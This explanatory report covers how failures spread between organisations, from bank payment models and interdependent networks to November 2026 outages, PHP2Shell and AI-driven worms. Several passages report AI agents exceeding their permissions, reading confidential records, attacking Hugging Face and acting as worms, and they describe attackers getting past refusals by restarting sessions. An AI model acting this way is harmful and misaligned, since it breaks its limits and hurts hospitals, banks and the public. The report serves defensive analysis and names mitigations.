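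Water companies can often switch to manual control as well. In April 2025 intruders opened a valve at a dam in western Norway. Water flowed out for about four hours before staff noticed and closed the valve, and nobody was hurt.

### A coding agent's route into a utility

An agent could most easily stop a utility the way criminals stopped Colonial. It would only need to enter the office network and alarm the people responsible for the controls. A pipeline operator that found agents like those at Hugging Face on its office network, and did not know who was running them or why, would have good reason to shut down.

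Reaching the controls would be harder, because the agent would have to either cross the barrier between the networks, perhaps with an engineer's stolen credentials, or work for a company that supplies control software. Utilities tend to test control-system updates at length and install them rarely. A faulty update would therefore reach substations much more slowly than the theatre calendar update reached hospitals, which would give someone time to notice the fault.

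The evidence for either route is indirect. It comes from what human attackers did in Ukraine and at Colonial Pipeline, and from what AI agents have done on ordinary office and cloud servers. Neither the agents at Hugging Face nor those in the UK AI Security Institute's exercise touched operational technology.

### Why a bank that cannot send money harms others

Customers usually notice a bank's computer failure when its app, cards or cash machines stop working. They can often use another card or cash for a day or two, though people with a single account and no savings have fewer choices. A failure in large payments between banks can do wider damage.

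Banks in the United States make many of these payments through Fedwire, which the Federal Reserve runs. Each bank keeps money, called reserves, at the Federal Reserve, and a payment moves reserves from one bank's account to another's. Banks count on incoming payments to cover outgoing ones. Suppose a bank starts the day with $2 billion, expects $5 billion from a larger bank and owes $6 billion to others. It would normally finish with $1 billion. If the larger bank cannot send the money, the smaller one is $4 billion short. It must borrow, or pay late and leave the banks it owes short of money.

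A bank whose computers fail still receives money, because the Federal Reserve keeps crediting its account, but it cannot send that money on. This happened after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when several large banks in New York stopped operating. Money and Banking explains that banks had been holding $13 billion of reserves overnight and sending more than $1.6 trillion a day, so each dollar changed hands about 125 times a day. The Federal Reserve had to supply a great deal of extra money to replace what was stuck.

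Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2022), in *Cyber risk and the U.S. financial system*, estimated what would happen if a cyberattack stopped one of the five most active banks from sending payments for a day. Those five account for about half of all payments on Fedwire. The method, which the working paper by Eisenbach and colleagues describes in detail, starts from the real payments on each day of 2018 and removes those sent by the attacked bank. For every other bank,

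R′ = R − P

where R is the reserves the bank actually had at the end of the day, P is what it had received from the attacked bank, and R′ is what it would have had left. The researchers call a bank impaired if R′ is far enough below its usual level.

On average, the attack would impair banks holding 31% of the assets in the network, not counting the attacked bank. The working paper had put this share at 38%. Only 6% of institutions were impaired in that estimate, but they held a large share of the assets because the biggest banks mostly pay one another. The basic calculation assumes that every other bank keeps paying as normal. If banks instead hold their money until they know what is happening, the missed payments can exceed two and a half times daily US economic output.

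In another scenario in the working paper, the researchers stopped every client of one technology provider at once. The clients included several large and medium-sized banks, and banks with 60% of assets became impaired on average. On 9% of days, a group of banks with less than $10 billion each could impair at least one of the largest banks. The total shortage grew from $122 billion on the first day to about $1 trillion by the fifth.

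An impaired bank in this study is short of reserves but not bankrupt, and the Federal Reserve could lend it what it needs. The researchers did not estimate how likely an attack is. In *When It Rains, It Pours* (2025), they calculate that the damage from an attack would have been about 50% greater during the market panic of February and March 2020, and note that no cyberattack has yet had truly systemic consequences for American finance.

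### A real attack on a payments supplier

A smaller version of the scenario occurred when a cyberattack took a supplier of banking technology offline for several days. Kotidis and Schreft (2025) used confidential records to study the attack in *The Propagation of Cyberattacks through the Financial System*. The supplier's customers struggled to send payments, even though, according to an earlier version of the study (2022), the Federal Reserve gave them extra time each day.

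Emergency plans at the banks and the supplier reduced the loss of payments by more than half, and large banks coped better than small ones. Banks that had never used the supplier still ran short because money they expected did not arrive. They drew on their reserves or borrowed, some of them from the Federal Reserve, and sent payments after normal hours, which kept the shortage from spreading further. The researchers call this contagion, as economists usually do, but it was a dependency failure, since nothing copied itself from bank to bank. Spare money contained it much as spare beds contain the loss of one hospital.

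A longer failure would harm many people who had never heard of the bank or supplier at fault. A company that does not receive a payment may be unable to pay wages, and a house sale can collapse if the money arrives a day late. Bank staff can send a few urgent payments by hand or through another bank, but Fedwire carried about $2.8 trillion a day in 2018, far too much to handle that way for long.

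### What central banks said about AI in 2026

The Bank of England has issued a series of warnings this year. In May, it said in a joint statement with the Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, that leading AI models could already outperform a skilled human practitioner in cyber work, according to Insurance Journal's *UK Firms Should Take Steps to Limit Risks From Frontier AI Models* (2026). The statement, published by the FCA, advised firms to consider automated, AI-based defences that could keep up with AI-driven attacks.

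In June the Bank of England's deputy governor, Sarah Breeden, said that financial rules had not been written with autonomous agents in mind. She thought it unrealistic to rely on "a human in the loop for all agent actions", according to Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets* (2026). PYMNTS's *BoE Warns Banks Against AI Cybersecurity Risks* (2026) reported that by October she was calling AI a "systemic risk" to the world's financial system.

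In a July letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee, the Bank of England's governor, Andrew Bailey (2026), argues that AI could cause outages even if no criminal ever used it. AI tools find so many flaws in existing software that banks and suppliers must install fixes faster and more often, and each hurried fix could break something. The Bank is considering whether vital systems should have a backup that could provide a minimum service, or whether firms should be able to rebuild their systems from scratch in an isolated environment.

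Bailey also gave reasons for calm. An AI's success in a simulated network did not prove that it could reliably attack a well-defended bank, the models were expensive to run at scale, and companies restricted access to the strongest ones. Some of these reasons have since weakened, as this autumn's cheap AI-run attacks on company websites showed.

OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face also became public later in July, after Bailey wrote the letter. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee cited such incidents in September as a further reason for firms to prepare, according to LBC's *AI hacking incidents heighten risks to financial security, Bank of England warns*. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, adds that both single agents and groups of them are difficult to control. These are informed judgements by people who can see banks' confidential plans, but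 they do not estimate the probability of a payments failure.

### A coding agent's route into a bank

Of the three sectors, banking gives coding agents the most direct route to critical systems. Hospitals buy most of their software, and utilities keep their control systems separate from their other systems. Large banks, however, write much of their own code, and some, such as Barclays, are giving coding agents to many of their developers. Even without an attack, an agent's change to a payments program could pass review, go live and stop the bank from sending money.

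A supplier's agent could do more damage, because one faulty release might stop many banks on the same morning. The closest estimate of what would follow is Eisenbach and colleagues' result for a shared provider, which does not depend on whether an attacker or a mistake caused the stoppage.

There is some evidence that agents and AI-assisted criminals have reached businesses' live systems. Business Standard reports that India's computer emergency team has described AI agents that exceeded their permissions during research and read confidential business records. The affected organisations found out only when the AI providers told them. The team has also warned of a criminal campaign in which AI tools cut the time between a break-in and its effects from days to hours. It has described attackers using compromised applications and credentials to make unauthorised transfers. But no bank appears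 to have publicly blamed a coding agent for stopping its payments. Banks also test payment software more heavily than most companies, and generally keep a second site or an older version ready to take over.

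## How failure passes between organisations without infection

Banks ran short of money when their payments supplier went offline, although their own computers had no malware. Pharmacies could not check patients' insurance after the attack on Change Healthcare, although their computers were not infected either. How far such a failure spreads depends on how closely organisations rely on one another and how many share a supplier.

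### Two networks that need each other

A power grid needs computers to control it, and the computers need electricity. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, worked out how much damage two such networks can take. In their model, each power station and one computer depend on each other, so if either stops, both do. A station also stops if it is cut off from the largest group of working stations that are still linked together, and the same rule applies to the computers.

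Suppose six stations are joined in a line in the order 1-2-3-4-5-6, and six computers in the order 2-6-3-4-1-5. Station 6 breaks down.

| Step | What stops | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computer 6 | It has no power |
| 2 | Computer 2 | Computer 6 was its only link to the others |
| 3 | Station 2 | It has lost its computer |
| 4 | Station 1 | Station 2 was its only link to the others |
| 5 | Computer 1 | It has no power |
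| 6 | Computer 5 | Computer 1 was its only link to the others |
| 7 | Station 5 | It has lost its computer |

Only stations 3 and 4 and their computers still work. If the stations had not needed computers, the other five would have kept running, because station 6 was at the end of the line. A review with nearly the same title, *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010), describes a similar chain in which one failed power station blacks out more than half the system.

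For large networks with randomly placed links, the equations that Buldyrev and colleagues derived can be reduced to one line each. P is the share of stations still working at the end, p is the share that survived the original fault, and k is the average number of links per station:

One network alone: P = p(1 − e^(−kP))

Two networks that need each other: P = p(1 − e^(−kP))²

The term e^(−kP) is the chance that a station has no link to the main body. In the pair, both the station and its computer need such a link, so the bracket is squared.

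A single network keeps a main body as long as p is above 1/k, but the pair needs p above 2.4554/k (the paper's abstract gives 2.445, apparently a slip). With four links per station, a single network holds together until 75% of its stations have failed, while the pair collapses at about 39%.

| Stations that fail at first | Still working, one network alone | Still working, two networks that need each other |
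|---|---|---|
| 20% | 76% | 71% |
| 35% | 59% | 46% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 39% | 54% | 0% |
| 50% | 40% | 0% |

The single network declines gradually throughout, while the pair looks only somewhat worse until it reaches the threshold and stops working entirely. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020), a review of this research, describes the same contrast between isolated and interdependent networks. An operator who had seen the pair survive the loss of 35% of its stations would have little reason to expect total collapse at 39%.

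Hubs help a single network survive random faults, because a few well-connected stations hold it together. But they make a pair of interdependent networks more vulnerable to those faults, because a hub in one network may depend on a computer in the other that has only one link, and the hub can then fail as easily as that computer does.

### Why real infrastructure is more forgiving

Few real services depend on each other as completely as the model requires. Hospitals have generators, and in Ukraine engineers closed the breakers by hand when the control computers were useless. *Modeling and Analysis of Cascading Failures in Interdependent Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018) cites a result that weakening this dependence enough turns the sudden collapse back into a gradual decline.

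Later models relax other assumptions. *Cascading failures in interdependent networks with finite functional components* (2016) lets small groups of parts keep working after they are cut off, as a town with its own power plant might. *Cascading Failures in Interdependent Networks with Multiple Supply-Demand Links and Functionality Thresholds* (2017) gives each part several suppliers instead of one.

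Real systems can also be more fragile than the model. Hospitals depend on electricity, water, telephones, payments and dozens of software suppliers, while each network in the model depends on only one other. The equations also leave out overload, in which a healthy machine fails because it has taken over the work of a broken one. The 39% threshold is therefore no guide to when a real grid would fail. The model is still useful because it shows that networks that depend heavily on each other can be close to collapse while most of what survived the first fault still works.

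### What NotPetya cost its victims' customers

The best measurement of losses passing from company to company comes from the NotPetya attack. In *Pirates without Borders*, Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2020) identified eight listed companies that the worm had hit, including Maersk, Merck and FedEx. They used a database of business relationships to find 233 customers and 320 suppliers of those companies. They then compared changes in the customers' and suppliers' profits with changes at firms of similar size in the same industry and country that had no link to a victim.

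Customers' annual operating profits fell by 1.3% of their assets relative to similar firms, a drop equal to about a quarter of what a typical company in the sample earned. Customers lost a total of $7.3 billion by a conservative estimate, four times the $1.8 billion that the eight victims reported.

The fourfold figure is uncertain. The margin of error on the fall in profits runs from about 0.1% to 2.5% of assets. The study may also understate the victims' own losses. It counts $670 million for Merck and $400 million for FedEx, while Tom Johansmeyer's later tally has $1.7 billion and $1 billion. With Johansmeyer's figures, the customers lost about twice as much as the victims. On either estimate, most of the measured damage fell on companies that the worm had not necessarily infected.

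Crosignani and colleagues found losses among the victims' direct customers, but no significant effect on the victims' suppliers or on their customers' customers. Customers that had five or more suppliers in the victim's industry did not lose profits. The others used up cash and borrowed from banks at higher interest rates, which let them avoid cutting jobs or investment. The researchers' summary for Liberty Street Economics, *Cyberattacks and Supply Chain Disruptions* (2021), warns that the outcome could have been much worse if NotPetya had also stopped the banks from lending.

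These results are reassuring about ordinary trade but less so about hospitals, which the study did not cover. A manufacturer that loses its shipping company can hire another, but none of the 200 hospitals in the scheduling example could replace its booking software in a week, even if five other suppliers sold something similar.

### CrowdStrike and the 1%

In July 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed the Windows computers that installed it, and airlines, banks, hospitals and government agencies around the world lost services. Yet the fault affected less than 1% of Windows machines, according to the US Congressional Research Service, as reported by Business Standard.

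A fault in such a small share of computers caused so much disruption because the affected machines were concentrated in organisations that other people rely on. An organisation that buys security software usually installs it on most of its machines, so one hospital could lose hundreds of computers at once while another lost none. If the fault had instead struck 1% of computers at random, a hospital with 2,000 would have lost about 20, and staff could have used others nearby.

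Some customers could still work by hand. Zonebourse's *JPMorgan déclare que la majorité des distributeurs automatiques de billets fonctionnent normalement* reports that tellers' computers failed in at least two of JPMorgan's New York branches that day, but the branches stayed open and tellers completed transactions manually.

### Six days in November 2026

Five large computer failures occurred between 12 and 17 November 2026. United Airlines and the hotel company Marriott also had outages that week.

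| Date | Organisation | What stopped | Stated cause | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Microsoft | Email and other office services worldwide | A hidden defect, extra traffic and reduced capacity | 23 hours 50 minutes |
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Departures from all US airports | A new router that flooded the network | A little over four hours |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Some payments and account access | A software bug | Several hours |
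| 17 November | Apple | Sign-in, the App Store and staff systems | An internal update | About four and a half hours for iCloud sign-in |
| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | Its classified internal network | Systems that did not restart after a security fix | Not published |

Microsoft's failure began with a fix that it started installing in July on the servers that direct traffic to Outlook and other services. The fix contained a defect that appeared only under certain heavy loads, and more readily on newer, more powerful machines. Microsoft released the fix in stages over several weeks and saw no trouble for more than three months, according to a statement by Charles Lamanna, a senior executive, in ETV Bharat's *Hidden Soft Error, Heavy Load Among 3 Factors Caused Microsoft Outage* (2026). The company's load tests had mostly used weaker machines.

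By 12 November, traffic from Teams, Microsoft's meetings and chat service, had moved to these servers from a separate set. Nearly 14% of capacity was out of service that day for an unrelated reason. At the busiest time of the American day, servers began to freeze. Software moved their traffic to the servers still running, which then froze too. If half the servers in such a system stop, each remaining server has to do twice the work.

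International Business Times Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) reports that more than 80% of the servers were affected at the worst point, but El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) gives that figure for North America only. Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026) reports that a mechanism meant to keep the failure local did not work. Reversing the faulty change was not enough, and engineers also had to restart each server, apply a repair and restart it again.

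British hospitals, already cut off from shared patient information, cancelled some operations, and the outage disrupted urgent cancer referrals. An early estimate by Anderson Economic Group put the total losses at about $7 billion. Microsoft had released the July change gradually, as cautious suppliers are supposed to do. A gradual release catches faults that appear immediately, but this fault needed a combination of conditions that did not occur until November.

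### The ground stop

American flights were halted on 13 November, the day after Microsoft's outage, as Montana Public Radio's *Old tech blamed for the ground stop that caused flight chaos* (2026) reported that evening. Some reports wrongly give the date as 12 November. The FAA ordered the halt at 3:54 pm Eastern time and lifted it at 8:15 pm, according to The Vanguard USA's *FAA Traces Nationwide Ground Stop to New Routers* (2026). Some accounts put the start at about 3:30, which may be why The Straits Times' *L3Harris refuses to turn over logs from November ground stop issue* calls it a "nearly five-hour" stop.

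On 1 December, the FAA's chief, Bryan Bedford, gave Congress a preliminary explanation of the nationwide ground stop. A technician from the contractor L3Harris was installing a router at a remote site in El Dorado, Arkansas, where an attempt in October had failed. The technician did not know that the main fibre-optic line had a fault that kept the router from configuring itself properly. FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* quotes Bedford's testimony that the technician "ultimately forced it through". The router then flooded the network with messages through a backup copper line.

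The flood disrupted radar and communications at 17 of the 22 regional centres that direct high-altitude flights. Controllers had trouble at times on both their main and backup lines, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FAA leader faces Congress* (2026). About 3,500 aircraft already in the air landed safely. Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide* (2026) reports that airlines cancelled more than 18,000 flights over three days, though the stop did not cause all of the cancellations.

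L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router. The transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, blames L3Harris, and on 2 December he asked the department's inspector general to investigate, according to MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop*. In both accounts, one small installation overwhelmed a national network. Bedford said early on that there was no evidence of anything malicious or related to AI, as Texas Public Radio's *FAA blames Friday's ground stop on 'equipment issue' during telecoms network upgrade* (2026) reported.

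### A bank, a phone maker and a spy agency

JPMorgan's failure was a small, brief case of the payments problem that Eisenbach and colleagues had modelled. Business Standard's *What we know about the online banking disruption affecting US customers* reports that customers of other banks also saw delays, and that a JPMorgan spokesperson said those banks were affected only as parties to its transactions. Outlook India's *JPMorgan Chase Outage* reports that an FBI official traced the fault to a software release that morning. Transactions were posting normally by about 6:30 pm Eastern time, according to International Business Times UK's *US Bank Outages*.

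Apple did not specify which internal system it had updated. International Business Times UK's *Apple Blames Internal Update After Outage Hits iCloud and Apple Pay* reports that iCloud sign-in failed between 4:45 pm and 9:15 pm GMT. According to The Straits Times' *Apple works to fix systems*, Apple's staff lost their internal sign-in system, remote access and the website they use to track outages. A company in that position has to fix the failure without some of the tools it would normally use.

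The NSA described its outage as a "temporary degradation" during scheduled maintenance. Reuters could not determine how long it lasted or how bad it was, according to The Straits Times' *Classified US national security communications network hit by outage*. BolNews' *NSA Classified Network Down, Campus Restricted* reports that the agency restricted access to its headquarters and closed the campus to most employees that night. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, linked the failure to security fixes for PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites. He said in an interview quoted in CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* that some systems had not come back up after staff installed the fixes.

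### Coincidence or a common cause

On 18 November Clayton told a House committee that these were separate outages associated with maintenance and technical changes, and "not a coordinated or state-sponsored attack", as The Vanguard USA's *DNI Clayton* (2026) reports. The affected organisations also denied being attacked.

Several experts doubted this. In the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’*, T.J. Marlin, who runs a technology company, called pure coincidence "statistically improbable" and suspected a shared supplier, update or dependency, possibly AI. Herbert Lin of Stanford thought a common agent very unlikely but would not rule it out. Marcus Rogers of Purdue asked how companies that did not yet know the cause could be sure it was not an attack.

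The explanations published after the first hours don't point to one culprit, although Rogers's question was a good one at the time. Microsoft's defect dated from July, and the FAA's trouble began with a damaged cable. Marlin's argument also depends on how often large organisations have outages in an ordinary week, and on how many outages people would have missed if flights had not just stopped across the country. Nobody quoted in the article gives those numbers.

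None of these accounts shows that a coding agent caused any of the outages. Microsoft ruled out AI tools as a cause, and Duffy said the FAA's new AI tool had played no part. JPMorgan and Apple did not say in their published explanations who or what wrote the faulty software. The evidence best supports the indirect role for AI that Andrew Bailey had warned of in July, where a large number of newly found flaws leads to hurried fixes.

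### PHP2Shell and the rush to patch

The flaws behind the NSA's trouble, together called PHP2Shell, could let an outsider take over a web server. Researchers at Calif, a security company, built working attacks in early August with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. People had noticed some of the underlying problems in 2024 but judged them too hard to exploit, according to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) reports that PHP's maintainers had known about the weakness for two years. The maintainers' organisation has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors.

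The researchers meant to keep the flaws secret until a fix was ready, but details leaked. Amazon recorded an attempted attack on 17 October. PHP published its emergency fix on 21 October, a day earlier than planned (Richter, 2026, *AI Found Catastrophic Vulnerabilities in PHP, Running on 70% of All Websites*). Cloudflare, which protects websites, saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement and millions by that night.

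Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency urged organisations to consider disconnecting any system they could not repair immediately. Many did, including the British government, which took 32 services offline, largely as a precaution. Some European hospitals shut their websites. Finland's state IT centre closed several services, and the Dutch parliament's site went down, according to Protos' *Remotely exploitable PHP bug found on 70% of world’s websites*. International Business Times UK's *Is AI Making the Internet Less Safe?* reports that services at banks, airlines and telecommunications companies were also disrupted.

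By 24 October the PHP Foundation, which supports the language's development, had seen no successful attack. As far as is known, the defence caused more disruption than the attackers did. The shutdowns may still have been justified, since millions of attempts against unprotected servers would probably have succeeded somewhere.

PHP2Shell was one of many flaws. Citing figures from two security companies, Vicens and Anand (2026) report for Reuters that Microsoft addressed more than 1,200 vulnerabilities in November, nearly 20 times as many as in November 2025. They also report that 100,000 flaws had been publicly disclosed across all software in 2026, and that attackers were known to have used 1,363 of them.

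The more fixes a company installs, the more likely it is that at least one will stop an important system. If each fix has a one in 1,000 chance of doing so, a company that installs 60 in a month has a 1 − 0.999^60, or about 6%, chance of at least one such failure. With 1,200 fixes, the chance is 1 − 0.999^1200, or about 70%. The one in 1,000 is invented, no company needs every fix Microsoft publishes, and fixes arrive in bundles, so the real figures would be different. Haste should make the odds worse. Yuval Itzchakov, whose company sells automated attack testing, told Reuters that emergency fixes reach core systems within hours, "often without the full testing cycle".

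Attackers are known to have used fewer than 1.4% of the flaws disclosed this year, so most fixes could probably have waited for proper tests. But defenders do not know in advance which fixes can wait.

It is still unclear how much of November's trouble came from hurried fixes. Clayton, speaking about the NSA, is the only named official to have tied an outage to a particular security fix, and Clayton dated the PHP update to about ten days earlier, although it was nearly four weeks old. Unnamed sources told the news site Nextgov/FCW that most of the outages appeared to be linked to rapid patching. Rapid patching could explain the outages at JPMorgan and Apple, which were both changing software at the time. It is a poor explanation for Microsoft, whose faulty fix had been running for months, and it does not fit the FAA, where a contractor was replacing old equipment.

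### When agents react to one another's failures

In a fictional disaster described on Schneier on Security, different companies' agents turn a minor bug into blackouts. Millions of self-driving cars then lose their connections and pull over, leaving ambulances stuck in traffic. In the market panic that follows, small investors' trading agents chase the price swings until governments close the markets. The column concedes that experts could quibble with the details, but argues that each agent does exactly what its owner wants and that the harm comes from their combined actions.

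Part of this has already happened without agents. When servers froze, Microsoft's software moved their traffic elsewhere, which was a sensible response to each frozen server but spread the failure. Drivers also spread a failure when they emptied petrol stations after the Colonial Pipeline shutdown. In July, OpenAI's agents brought down a shared package service just by sending it too many requests, though all the agents belonged to one company.

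The agents' choices could determine whether one company's failure spreads to others. Suppose ten cloud companies of equal size each run at 85% of capacity, and one fails. If its customers move to the other nine in equal numbers, each of those rises to about 94% and copes. If the customers' agents each reserve the space they need at three companies, in case one turns them away, the extra demand triples and the nine companies would each need about 113% of their capacity. They would start to refuse customers or fail, even though the customers needed no more servers than before.

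How agents would behave in that position is conjecture. They might reserve too much capacity, or they might detect the shortage and postpone work that can wait, which fixed software cannot easily do. Agents built on the same model might all make the same choice at once. The column suggests that AI developers test what happens when different models interact and publish the results. For a cloud failure, such a test could measure how much spare capacity agents reserve and whether they release it.

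## What stops a cascade from growing

Spare capacity is one reason a failure at one company may not bring down the next. A failure can also be contained because a worm runs out of machines it can break into, a reviewer rejects a bad change, or a hospital works on paper until its computers are running again. The table shows where each limit would apply in two cases. In one, the hospital scheduling supplier releases a faulty update like the one that blanked the theatre lists. In the other, a worm has entered one hospital's scheduling server and could spread from there.

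| Limit | Faulty update from the supplier | Worm inside one hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Few vulnerable machines | No effect, because all 200 hospitals install the update | The worm finds few computers it can break into |
| Different products | Hospitals with other scheduling software keep working | An attack on one product may fail on another |
| Segmentation | No effect | Keeps the worm away from the laboratory and other hospitals |
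| Access to an AI model | No effect | Stops the worm only if it needs a model |
| Detection and cancelled credentials | Staff notice the fault and the supplier withdraws the update | Staff find the worm, and the passwords it stole stop working |
| Human review | A reviewer at the supplier may spot the date change | No effect once the worm is loose |
| Patching | No effect until the supplier issues a corrected version | Closes the flaw the worm uses |
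| Delayed adoption | Hospitals that wait can skip the faulty version | Leaves known flaws open for longer |
| Manual working and backups | Staff rebuild the lists while the supplier restores the old version | Staff treat patients while engineers rebuild the servers |

### Few machines are both reachable and vulnerable

An outbreak dies out if each infection causes, on average, fewer than one more. Most of a worm's attempts to spread fail because the target machine is out of reach or has no flaw the worm can use.

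An outbreak of an AI-driven worm dies out if each copy infects fewer than one other machine on average. Suppose each copy can reach 40 machines before staff remove it. It attacks each vulnerable machine once and succeeds 44% of the time, the rate at which the laboratory worm built by Guan and colleagues exploited weaknesses. If 5% of the machines are vulnerable, each copy infects 40 × 0.05 × 0.44 = 0.88 others on average, and the outbreak dies out. If every machine is vulnerable, as in the laboratory, each copy infects 17.6 others on average, and the outbreak grows.

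A shortage of targets has limited real outbreaks, including Slammer. Attackers also use very few of the flaws that people find. Google's researchers saw attackers use 0.23% of the flaws disclosed between January and August, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). The share could be as high as 1.4%, based on figures Reuters published in November.

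AI agents weaken this limit because they can exploit more kinds of vulnerability than a conventional worm. In the example, raising the vulnerable share from 5% to 6% lifts new infections per copy to 1.06, so the outbreak grows.

Organisations can respond by making fewer machines reachable. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reports that 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four ways: attacks on public-facing applications, attacks on remote services, phishing, or misuse of valid accounts. Taking unneeded services off the internet removes targets for the first two. It does not stop a poisoned update, because the hospitals' servers download updates themselves.

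### Differences between systems

In 2003 Dan Geer and six other security specialists, including Bruce Schneier, argued in *CyberInsecurity* that Microsoft's dominance was a security risk, because one flaw can expose nearly all computers when nearly all of them run the same system. They suggested that no operating system should run on more than half the computers in a critical industry.

Later failures support the argument. Hospitals that used a competitor's security software kept their computers running when the CrowdStrike update failed. Customers of companies hit by NotPetya maintained their profits if they had enough alternative suppliers.

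The benefit of dividing hospitals among several products depends on the products failing independently. Suppose a scheduling product has a 5% chance each year of a failure that stops every hospital using it. If all 200 hospitals use one product, there is a 5% chance that all of them stop. If they divide evenly among four products, the chance that at least one product fails rises to about 19%, but the chance that all four fail in the same year is 0.05⁴, or one in 160,000.

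Now suppose the four suppliers' coding agents all run on the same AI model, and there is a 1% chance each year that attackers find a weakness the model wrote into all four products. The yearly chance of all 200 hospitals stopping is then about 1%, some 1,600 times higher than before. These percentages are invented, but laboratory tests have found that a model repeats the same flaws in unrelated programs.

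Differences between machines are also a weaker barrier to an AI-driven worm than to an ordinary one. The network that Guan and colleagues built included Windows and five versions of Linux, and the worm spread through the mixture. The variety still slowed it down. The worm succeeded in 72% of its attempts to gain administrator rights by one common method, but in fewer than half of its attempts at the Windows equivalent.

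### Segmentation

Segmentation limits how many other machines an infected machine can reach. It protected customer data at Postman when the npm worm got in. Nobody has shown that the ransomware at Colonial Pipeline spread from the office network to the pipeline's controls.

The strongest AI models are getting better at crossing such barriers. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* describes tests on Zero Energy, the hardest simulated network the UK AI Security Institute has built. The network has stronger security controls than the institute's earlier ones, and nobody deliberately planted a way in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke through in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the Hugging Face attack, never broke through.

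The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and the tests did not show whether a model could evade a capable security team. But they supersede the earlier test that Marcus Hutchins cited when he doubted that AI could cause a large outbreak. Good barriers may now only delay the best models from getting into a hospital's systems, not prevent it.

Coding agents can also cross a barrier with permission. In May 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) published joint guidance on AI agents. The guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026), describes a hypothetical customer-support agent connected to another company's scheduling tool. The system checks permissions only at start-up, so an attacker who takes over the tool can use the agent's access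 to customer accounts. Because the system is poorly segmented, the attacker can then reach the agents that handle billing and refunds.

Zha and Wang found that ordinary access controls did not stop their agent worms, because each agent did only things it had permission to do. They propose tracking which text came from outside, keeping it out of the files an agent trusts, and removing an agent's most dangerous powers when it has just read such text. These defences blocked all of their attacks and left ordinary work running, but they did not test them against anyone else's attacks. With these defences, an agent at the scheduling supplier that had read a hospital's message could still draft a repair but could not publish it.

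### Access to an AI model

An AI-driven worm stops working if it loses its model. Companies that run models can therefore end some attacks by closing an account or stopping a run. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). The attack on Hugging Face faded when most of the agents' runs ended.

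Models that anyone can download, such as the one in the laboratory worm, run without an account that a provider could close. Over the past four years, chipmakers have shipped millions of chips of the kinds that ran the worm's model.

In November, officials at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wrote that attackers were combining hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). These resellers sell access to commercial models, so a customer banned by a provider may be able to regain access through one.

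Johnson also quotes Eric Loui of CrowdStrike, who said that dozens of hacking groups increasingly leave decisions to AI agents, which often run on older models with safeguards that are easy to overcome. If the model refuses, the attacker starts a new session and tries again. In an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the hackers named the target and asked for a way in without explaining how to look for one. The agent found and exploited a flaw in 90 minutes.

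Downloadable models are four to seven months behind the best ones in hacking skill, according to figures from the ratings company Moody's (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*). If that gap holds, a downloadable model could match GPT-6.2 Astra's result by about mid-2027. A model that strong would probably need several powerful chips to run, and few hospital computers have even one. Engineers could check the machines that have such chips first, but that would not help against a conventional worm.

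### Detection and stolen credentials

Finding infected machines quickly gives each one less time to infect others. Cancelling stolen credentials closes another route, as it did at Trigger.dev once staff noticed the intruder.

AI-run attacks are easy to notice at present because the hacking frameworks that criminals use try every weakness they can find in quick succession, which leaves many traces. The NCSC warns that this "may not always be the case" if later frameworks put stealth first (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

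Defenders can also exploit an agent's thoroughness. The NCSC recommends leaving decoy credentials where no legitimate user would look, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. The scheduling supplier could put a fake publishing token on its build machine. Anyone who tried to use it would set off an alarm and waste time.

Agents' thoroughness also helps attackers. A key that a programmer left on a server years ago might once have gone unnoticed, but an agent can find it in minutes. However, the laboratory worm's copies shared the passwords they stole, so changing a stolen password would have made it useless to every copy.

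A hijacked coding agent is harder to detect than an intruder, because publishing code and opening databases are part of its job. The Five Eyes agencies warn that when an attacker works through a trusted agent, the logs look legitimate. If the agent had its own credentials, engineers could tell its actions from the programmer's and cancel its access without locking the programmer out.

### Human review

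A reviewer can stop a bad change before it reaches anyone, as a maintainer did during the UK AI Security Institute's exercise. According to ICAEW's *Cyber roundup new AI agent risks and how to address them*, the institute identified human review and good security practice as critical to limiting the damage in that incident.

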